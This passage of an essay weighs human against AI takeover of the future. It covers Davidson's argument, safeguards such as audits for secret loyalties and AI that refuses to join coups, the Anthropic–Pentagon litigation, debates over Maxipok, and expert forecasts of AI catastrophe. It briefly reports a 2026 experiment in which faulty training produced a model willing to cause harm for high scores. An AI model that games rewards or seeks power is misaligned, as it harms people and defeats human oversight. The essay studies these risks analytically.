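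But the average AI and the average human are the wrong ones to compare, as Davidson says, because only some of them would seize power. Suppose humans have an average moral score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AIs have a higher average, 1, but a standard deviation of 2, because we know much less about what they will value. In each group, the 16% most willing to seize power do so. If moral scores and willingness follow normal distributions, the average score of those who take over is

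$$\mu - 1.53\,\rho\,\sigma$$

where μ is the group's average, σ is its standard deviation and ρ measures how closely willingness to seize power goes with bad values, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one). If ρ is 1 for both groups, the humans who take over average −1.5 and the AIs −2.1, so the AIs are worse even though AIs in general are better. If ρ is 0.3 for both, the humans average −0.5 and the AIs 0.1.

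Davidson thinks the connection is fairly weak for AI. Whether an AI seizes power would depend mostly on whether it respects the law and accepts human control, and developers might fail to teach it that while still giving it decent goals. He thinks the connection could be strong for humans, because people who seize power tend to be self-obsessed, manipulative and callous. If ρ were 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AI, the humans would average −1.2, far below the AIs.

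He also worries about the very worst cases, in which a sadistic or vengeful human ruler could use superintelligence to make people suffer on an enormous scale. An AI with strange goals would have no such motive. Human rulers could also make disastrous mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, though they could avoid these by taking its advice.

Davidson's own doubts are about how future AI will be trained. Developers increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward finishing the job, and an AI driven mainly by efficiency and steady progress might fill the future with activity that has no value to anyone. This worry has become more serious since he wrote, because Anthropic's 2026 experiment with faulty training environments produced a model willing to cause harm for high scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that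 several people there had already concluded that human takeover is probably better on average.

For people alive now, a human takeover looks less dangerous than an AI takeover, because a human ruler has no reason to make Earth uninhabitable. For the long-run future, there is no strong case that either would be worse. There have been many human dictators, but none had superintelligence, and no AI has seized power.

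### The alignment trade-off

*Misalignment or misuse?* sets out a dilemma in which better alignment protects people from AI but gives a would-be dictator a better tool. Suppose, for example, that misaligned AI would take over in 40% of cases, and that someone would use aligned AI to take over in 10%.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | AI takeover | Human takeover | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
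| 90% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| 90%, with safeguards against human takeover | 4% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

Better alignment nearly doubles the chance of a human takeover here, but it halves the total chance of a takeover by either humans or AI. With these figures, someone would prefer that alignment research fail only if they thought a human takeover more than four times as bad as an AI takeover. If aligned AI led to a takeover as often as misaligned AI, alignment would not reduce the total, and the choice would depend entirely on which kind of takeover is worse.

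The last row shows the outcome if safeguards cut the chance of human takeover from 10% of aligned cases to 3%. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several such safeguards. AI companies could adopt rules against helping anyone seize power, build them into their models, and apply them to their own executives. Outside experts could audit models for secret loyalties. Companies could share their most capable systems with several independent groups, such as different branches of government, and governments could buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

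Some of these measures would help against both dangers. Auditors need much the same tools to find a secret loyalty as to find a goal that arose by accident, and a log of everything an AI does can expose a disobedient AI or a treacherous official. Other measures would reduce one danger but increase the other. Merging all advanced AI research into one project could end a reckless race and leave more time for safety work, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran the project.

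AI that can refuse its owner raises a similar difficulty, because people also want to be able to correct AI or shut it down if it goes wrong. Developers could reduce the conflict by training AI to refuse to take part in a coup but not to resist in any other way. A ruler could not use such an AI to fire on a crowd, but could still switch it off. This works only if the ruler cannot retrain the AI to obey, so someone else must have a say in its training.

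### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of who should decide how AI is used became a legal one in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

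The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might invoke a law that treats Claude as essential and force the company to supply it without limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk.

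Amodei's argument was partly technical, since Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would also let a ruler do without informers and soldiers.

The government argued that elected leaders, and the officials they appoint, should decide how the military uses its tools. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a serious point even for someone who mainly fears coups, because a company that can decide what an army's AI will do has power that no voter gave it.

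In practice, Anthropic had little power. The California court found that the limits existed only in the contract, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The contract would probably not have deterred an official planning a coup. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Buying from several companies protects a government against a disloyal supplier, but it also lets the government replace one that refuses. A refusal would restrain a determined government only if the other capable suppliers refused too.

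Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It noted that the government no longer claimed Anthropic had back-door access to models it had delivered, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that motives did not matter under the broader law. Even without a back door, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of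 Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also took seriously the possibility that an over-restricted model would shut down during a military operation.

Any AI developer can change what its model will do when it trains the next version, which is also why Davidson and colleagues want independent audits for secret loyalties. There is no evidence that Anthropic hid anything in Claude, and the company stated its two limits openly. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

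On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens all defence contractors, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the September ruling remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

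## Whether the value of the future is all or nothing

A future under a dictator or a misaligned AI could be almost worthless, or only somewhat worse than the alternatives. If nearly all likely futures are either worthless or superb, avoiding catastrophe is nearly all that matters for the long run. If many fall in between, it also matters a great deal which future the survivors get.

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi recall in *Beyond Existential Risk* that he had earlier written that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being. Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, so it gives no reason to prefer a wonderful future to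 a fairly good one.

### Bostrom's two categories

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) accepted in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that the far future matters enormously, but denied that this makes reducing existential risk the best way to improve it. People might also make smaller changes to civilisation's path. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else soon would have, so his work mostly sped up progress. But if different people had written the US Constitution, it might have been a different document, and it is hard to change now. Some effects of this kind might last as long as civilisation does.

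Bostrom replied by email that many such changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He thought the concept worked best if the likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. If scenarios varied continuously, people would need a more complicated calculation. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many good enough civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path. But he conceded that the world's values and its ability to coordinate might vary by degrees, and that the value of the long-run outcome might vary with them.

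### Splitting an action's impact in two

MacAskill and Assadi turn this exchange into a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with a catastrophe counting as zero. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The gain in expected value is

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

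The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, terrorists can make biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments have to decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also make control over citizens permanently more authoritarian and reduce cultural diversity, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If a safe future without the world government is worth 100, the change in expected value is

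$$(1 - 0.99)\times 100 + 1\times(95 - 100) = 1 - 5 = -4$$

Maxipok recommends the world government even though it makes the future 4% worse in expectation. With these figures, forming it would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

The example depends on the loss being permanent. If the government loosened its control after a thousand years and civilisation lasted a billion, the loss would be only about five parts in a hundred million, and it would be right to follow Maxipok.

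To test Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. For instance, an action with at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would always have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that this would follow from Dichotomy and two further assumptions. Dichotomy is the claim that the values of possible futures cluster near zero and near the top whatever we do, where value means the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. The further assumptions, which they call fairly innocuous, are that we can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters.

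The assumption about differences within a cluster is stricter than it sounds. Suppose that every future is worth either 0 to 5 or 95 to 100. The world-government case fits this pattern, since it moves the future from 100 to 95, yet Maxipok still gives the wrong answer. If the most anyone can do is cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, then we can safely ignore differences between good futures only if they are much smaller than 1%.

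### Whether good societies become the best ones

Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best path would support Dichotomy if, for example, any society good enough to achieve 1% of possible value eventually achieved 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which makes an object that comes close enough to a planet fall into orbit or crash, so that it cannot stay suspended halfway.

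An immortal dictator is a problem for this view. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid finding out in case the knowledge changed his mind. He would have no competitors to force him to change course. Even without a dictator, people might never work out what is good, or earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on it.

Great wealth could still push people towards doing good. Suppose someone gets utility ln x from spending x dollars on herself and y/1,000,000 from spending y dollars on moral causes. She spends the first million dollars on herself, because until then she values another dollar for herself more than a dollar given away, and she gives away the rest. She would therefore give away half of a $2 million fortune and 99.9% of a $1 billion one. If most people are like this, a rich enough civilisation might devote nearly all its resources to doing good, even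 if its people care about it only weakly.

But some selfish desires also keep growing with wealth. Someone might want to live as long as physics allows, or to collect galaxies. A person who wants to be the richest alive can stop once he is, but a thousand such people may compete without limit. Moral spending can also be wasted, for example on endless temples to a god who does not exist. The argument is a good reason to expect that people's strongest large-scale ambitions will shape the future, but those ambitions may not be good.

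The Effective Altruism Forum user simon 1 replies that moral ambitions might converge. Two people who want to do whatever turns out to be right can pool their evidence and should come to agree, whereas someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows would disagree whatever the evidence showed. The mathematical results behind this idea usually assume that people share prior beliefs, which is doubtful in ethics. People might also all come to agree on something mediocre.

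In *Beyond Maxipok* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a different reason to expect something close to two clusters. He thinks getting near the best future requires many correct decisions, which people would almost never make by luck. He concludes that great futures come from reliably good ways of making decisions, and that people using these would probably get nearly everything right. For example, the chance of getting twenty crucial decisions all right is about one in a million for someone who is right half the time, about 1% for someone who is right 80% of the time, and about 82% for someone who is right 99% of the time.

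This argument works if a single mistake ruins everything. If each decision contributed a twentieth of the value, someone who was right half the time would usually achieve about half the possible value, a middling result that Dichotomy excludes. Some mistakes do seem ruinous, such as filling space with machines that feel nothing because we wrongly believe they are happy, but others, such as sharing wealth a little unfairly, seem to remove only some of the value.

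In Cotton-Barratt's rough picture, many possible futures have a value near zero and many are great, with the great ones similar in value. He gives a small probability to hellish futures and a little to futures between near zero and great. Yet he thinks avoiding catastrophe in the foreseeable future is not enough, because a thoughtful dictatorship might survive every danger and still miss what is valuable. He also wants to make "good reflective governance" more likely, meaning institutions that think well enough about their own values to eventually reach a great future. He thinks it is too early to commit to a particular design for such institutions because nobody yet understands what they need.

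### Whether value has a ceiling

Dichotomy might also hold if a near-best future were easy to achieve. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a society of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and almost completely free, with no war and very little suffering among animals or digital beings. Few people would give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that nothing could be a thousand times better, and perhaps that such a society is close to the best possible.

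One way to express this idea is to put a limit on the total:

$$V = f\left(\sum_i v_i\right)$$

Here v_i is the well-being of person i, and f is a function, such as tanh, that always rises but never passes a ceiling. With tanh, a civilisation with a total well-being of 3 on some scale would get 99.5% of the maximum value, and one a million times larger could add only the remaining 0.5%. A ceiling also avoids the conclusion that people should make huge sacrifices for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

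However, the ceiling would have to be low enough that few surviving civilisations fell well short of it. It would also have to be well above the level of today's world, or there would be little to gain from a long future.

Another difficulty is that the value of our actions would depend on how much well-being exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If the universe already contains a great deal, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the value curve is nearly straight over such a small range. Suppose that aliens already supply well-being of 1 on the tanh scale and humanity can add at most 0.01. Adding 0.01 is then worth about 1.99 times as much as adding 0.005, so achieving half as much has about half the value, and futures no longer cluster near the top.

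Suffering is a more serious difficulty because its badness seems to have no comparable limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, even though a wonderful society ten times as large may not seem ten times as good. If so, someone facing the smaller hell should accept a gamble between the larger hell and a painless death for everyone only if the chance of painless death is above 90%. Bad futures would then vary enormously in value, and making one of them less bad could matter more than anything else.

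It might even be better if humanity did not survive. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that we could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as the future can get, while suffering can grow with every star, the worst future is around 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a one-in-10²¹ chance of that future would make survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this would have a reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

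simon 1 doubts that the far future could contain vast numbers of lives worse than death, since people living them could usually end them. The exception simon worries about is someone creating suffering in order to threaten those who care about it. But a cruel ruler could also prevent his victims from dying, and even something very unlikely is usually far more probable than one in 10²². A ceiling on value therefore seems to be a poor basis for Dichotomy unless there is also a limit to how bad things can get.

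### Whether the best uses of resources are vastly better

The best use of matter and energy might produce far more value than almost anything else people would do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium would be the kind of computer that creates the most pleasure per unit of energy.

They call this claim Extremity of the Best. The precise claim is that, for the same resources, uses within 10% of the most efficient produce on average more than a thousand times as much value as the other uses with any positive value that people are likely to choose. If this is true, then on a scale where a society that makes only valorium scores 100, most other societies score less than 0.1.

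Whether the value of the future is all or nothing depends on what people are likely to do, and people will often be trying to make something good. Even if nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, that doesn't show that a good future is unlikely. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are also not cars, yet General Motors makes cars reliably.

Human experience gives mixed evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky described the bliss of his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But psychologists have found that sensations such as brightness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. There is some sign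 that pleasant feelings do too, which would make extreme differences in their intensity rare.

Some experiences could be far more valuable than others and still have diminishing returns. For example, holding a newborn baby might be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two options. The first is ten years as good as the best experiences of your life. The second is three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option seems to think that the best possible experience is not much more than a thousand times better than the best they have had.

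They admit that we may be unable to imagine it. Evolution has also made terrible pain easier to produce than great joy. An animal can lose its whole future in minutes but can gain nothing comparable in that time, so fear and pain had to be intense. Minds that weren't shaped by the need to survive might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

A few uses of resources could be much better than average without the value of the future being all or nothing, so it matters how much better they are. In a lognormal distribution, a common shape with a long upper tail, one case in a thousand is at least 22 times the median if the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1, and at least about 10,600 times the median if it is 3. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for future uses of resources. The claim is even harder to test if value includes things other than pleasure, since there is no obvious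 way to measure how much better the deepest appreciation of beauty is than enjoying an ordinary sunset. MacAskill and Assadi suspend judgement, which seems right.

### What happens if groups divide the future

Even if valorium were a thousand times better than anything else, the future could have a middling value. One group might control a third of the stars and make valorium, while other groups used the rest to build monuments. MacAskill and Assadi write in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, that the value of the future would then rise continuously with the share that goes to the best uses. If star systems are easy to defend, the groups could keep their original shares indefinitely. Individuals might also divide their wealth between selfish and moral purposes.

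This matters for decisions because people could influence the shares. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that 30% of resources would then go to valorium, so a surviving future is worth about 30. Raising that share to 31% adds about 0.9 to expected value, while raising the chance of survival to 91% adds only 0.3. The first change adds three times as much value without reducing existential risk.

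If value had a ceiling, division among groups would be less of a problem for Dichotomy, because even a modest share might get close to the maximum. But this holds only if the other groups do not create something terrible.

Cotton-Barratt gives divided futures only a small probability because groups that want different things might trade resources so that each gets most of what it wants. For instance, people who care mainly about a few sacred places could give up distant galaxies to people who want as much energy as possible. Trade would help less if both groups wanted the same galaxies for incompatible purposes.

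simon 1 makes a cleverer objection, that division among enough groups could make Dichotomy more plausible. Suppose that every group controls an equal share and has an independent 30% chance of making valorium. With ten groups, the share of resources used for valorium has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With a thousand groups this falls to 1.4, and with a million it is below 0.05. Almost every surviving future would then be worth about 30, so the main question would be whether humanity survived until the division.

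The calculation is correct if the groups are independent and nobody can change the 30%. But the groups would probably share a history, and they might all rely on AI from the same few developers, so one decision about how to train that AI could raise or lower the figure everywhere. Even if all surviving futures had nearly the same value, people might be able to change that value. In the earlier example, changing it by one point would still matter three times as much as changing the chance of survival by one point.

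### Uncertainty about Dichotomy itself

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best uses of resources are. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. If you think there is a 50% chance that the future is worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance that its value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, you should give a 30% chance to a value between 20 and 80. Your overall expectation is then not all or nothing.

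They admit that this argument is too quick, because the two views might differ on how much is at stake. If the best future on the two-peaked view were a thousand times better than the best on the other, all the evenly spread futures would be worth at most 0.1 on the same scale. Your overall probability distribution would then put about 75% near zero and 25% at 100, and Dichotomy would hold after all.

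Objective moral truths do not guarantee that societies converge, because people could know such a truth and ignore it. simon 1 also rejects the idea that less would be at stake without such truths, since many philosophers who deny them still think we ought to help the poor whatever our attitudes happen to be. Both points count against the argument that the stakes are higher if societies converge because convergence requires objective moral truths and morality matters less without them.

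A ceiling on value does not seem to raise the stakes. MacAskill and Assadi consider five ways of putting different moral theories on one scale, such as assuming that stubbing your toe is equally bad under all of them. None of the five makes the best future worth more with a ceiling than without one.

By contrast, if Extremity of the Best is true, the best futures are better on two of the five methods, including the stubbed toe. But even more extreme versions of the claim would then dominate. Suppose you give a 10% chance to the best uses being a thousand times better than the rest, 1% to a hundred thousand times and 0.1% to ten billion times. Multiplying each chance by the size of the advantage gives 100, 1,000 and ten million, so the view you find least likely outweighs the others, and you could keep adding more extreme views without end. This is a good reason not to derive Dichotomy from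 uncertainty in this way, though it leaves open whether the best uses are vastly better.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his Effective Altruism Forum comments, Cotton-Barratt objects that Maxipok is a heuristic and so cannot be false. He argues that no heuristic always gives the right answer, and that Maxipok should be judged by how often it does compared with other rules people might follow. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi have refuted a much stronger principle that Bostrom may never have held. He also complains that they show only that better actions may exist, not that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed Maxipok.

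The objection is fair, because Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", and a rule of thumb can still be useful even if it fails in an invented case about a world government. A simple rule may also attract more support than a complicated one. OscarD, a commenter in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), suggests that more people will help to prevent extinction than to change the long-run path of civilisation, which makes preventing extinction easier but leaves the other work more neglected. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some people have treated Maxipok as more than a rule of thumb, and the criticism succeeds against them.

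Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to avoid them. If 90% of harmful lock-ins each destroyed 95% of the future's value and the rest each destroyed 30%, for example, the milder ones would account for only about 3% of the expected loss. Ignoring them would make very little difference, unless they were much easier to prevent.

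Maxipok would then be more defensible, but people following it would also have to worry about the values of whoever gains power, how they divide space and what rights digital beings have, because a bad decision about any of these might be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on the same questions. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether most harmful lock-ins destroy more than 90% of value. Cotton-Barratt offers an intuition that they do, but no evidence. The claim would be plausible if the best uses of resources were vastly better than the others, or if one wrong decision could ruin everything.

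Another defence of focusing on catastrophe is that the effects of everything else fade. But if only extinction had permanent effects, the right rule would be to keep civilisation going, and preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority, since a civilisation of AIs descended from ours would survive. MacAskill estimates a chance below 1% that an event before 2100 stops life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a chance above 50% that some event by then meaningfully affects the long-term value of our civilisation. Both are personal estimates, and the higher one depends on AI or space settlement making some human choices last.

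### One winner or many

Dichotomy is a claim about the future's value, so rejecting it doesn't rule out outcomes that are extreme in other ways. Suppose three countries emerge from an intelligence explosion, divide the galaxy by treaty and build unbreakable defences. The future would be unrecognisable and permanently settled. But if one country used its share superbly, another wasted its share and the third did something in between, the future might have half the value it could have had.

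How close the future comes to all-or-nothing therefore depends partly on how many powers an explosion leaves in control.

| | One power controls everything | Many groups divide control |
|---|---|---|
| Best uses of resources are vastly better | Usually close to worthless or close to the best | Anywhere in between, depending on the groups' shares |
| Best uses are only somewhat better | Anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on the ruler | Often middling |

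The top left cell most resembles Dichotomy. An explosion that gave one developer or country a decisive lead would remove the main obstacle to Dichotomy, which is the division of power. Even then, the future could have intermediate value, because a single ruler might devote a third of the galaxies to the best purpose he knew and use the rest to glorify himself.

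## How likely the extreme outcomes are thought to be

The typical AI researcher gives substantial probability to outcomes that are merely good, neutral or bad, rather than expecting the future to be all or nothing. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked thousands of AI researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity. These are "extremely good" (such as a rapid rise in human flourishing), "on balance good", roughly neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (such as human extinction).

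### What AI researchers answer

The newest published answers date from October 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues took part in the 2023 round, 15% of those invited. Their median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. Someone who gave exactly those two answers would have 85% left for the three outcomes in between.

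In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers by Zhang and colleagues, the median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 27% for good, 16% for neutral, 10% for bad and 2% for extremely bad. The middle three account for 53 of the 75 percentage points (medians don't have to add up to 100%). In both surveys, answers seem to cluster in the middle and lean towards good.

This is only weak evidence against Dichotomy, because the survey question is about how good the outcome will be for humanity. A world that is "on balance good" in that sense could still achieve less than 1% of the value that MacAskill and Assadi think might be possible.

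Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, a 17% response rate. Over the following year, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, even though the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 round invited people from four more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were similar to those of the other respondents.

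The survey also asked about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But when asked directly, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The question about good and bad outcomes did not mention an explosion, so the answers cover futures both with and without one.

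### Individual answers and group averages

In 2023, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, but the average was 9%. A minority of very worried people raises the average without affecting the median. For example, answers of 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 30% from five people would give the same median and average.

Averages can also hide what individuals think. If half of a group is certain that the outcome will be extremely good and the other half is certain that it will be extremely bad, the group average is 50% for each extreme. The average would be the same if everyone thought the two extremes were equally likely. And if five people were each certain of a different one of the five outcomes, the average would be 20% for each, although nobody is uncertain.

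Individual answers in 2023 varied widely, but about 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. These probabilities fall well short of an expectation that one extreme or the other will happen.

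### Superforecasters and experts

According to Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events over months or a few years. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert and 4.75% for the median general expert on existential risk.

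*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months to debate and incentives to share their best arguments.

In a smaller 2023 project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't show how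 far apart forecasters and experts are in general.

The two groups disagreed much more about timing than about whether AI would ever do great harm. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, to a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years that included a large fall in population or very low well-being. Both groups thought that AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking would probably exist by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and an intelligence explosion would make that assumption false.

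### Slow and rapid progress compared

The institute's newer work comes closer to testing whether faster AI progress makes extreme outcomes more likely. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, meaning one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel answered separately for a world where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant and for one where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

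| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts therefore think that rapid progress makes such a catastrophe about five times as likely this century. The main reason they gave in writing was that society would have less time to adapt. The comparison may understate the effect of an explosion, because a world with slow progress until 2030 could still have an explosion in 2040, and the experts' 2% estimate for slow progress includes that possibility.

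The same panel expects rapid AI progress to affect politics. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today. Experts who gave higher probabilities argued that such progress widens the range of political outcomes, mostly by adding less democratic ones.

The panel also expects large gains in health and wealth from rapid progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expect average life satisfaction to stay nearly flat until 2040, however fast AI advances. Some doubted that the new wealth would be widely shared. These forecasts suggest that rapid progress widens the range of outcomes mostly towards worse ones, at least over the next few decades. They offer little evidence about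 the very long run, when most of an extremely good future would have to happen.

The experts are more confident that AI will matter than they are about whether it will be good or bad. In spring 2026 they gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be like that of electricity, 24% that it would be like that of agriculture, and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A large impact isn't necessarily a good one. Agriculture, for example, left many early farmers worse fed.

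### Estimates by individual researchers

Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that unaligned AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put the total risk from all causes at one in six. That total covers existential catastrophes of every kind, though people often quote it as the chance of extinction.

Carlsmith reached his figure by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in his argument. He gave 65% to powerful, affordable AI agents by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to aligned agents being much harder to build than misaligned ones, 65% to damaging attempts to gain power, 40% to these permanently disempowering humanity, and 95% to that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. AI progress since then has made his first two steps look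 much more likely. If both were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the product would be about 10%.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence, but they give no date.

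| Source | Date | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within 100 years | 10% |
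| Carlsmith | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| Hinton | 2024 | AI causes human extinction | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Everyone dies, if someone builds superintelligence with present methods | None given | Close to certain |
| Christiano | 2026 | AI takeover | Within 3 years | "High" |

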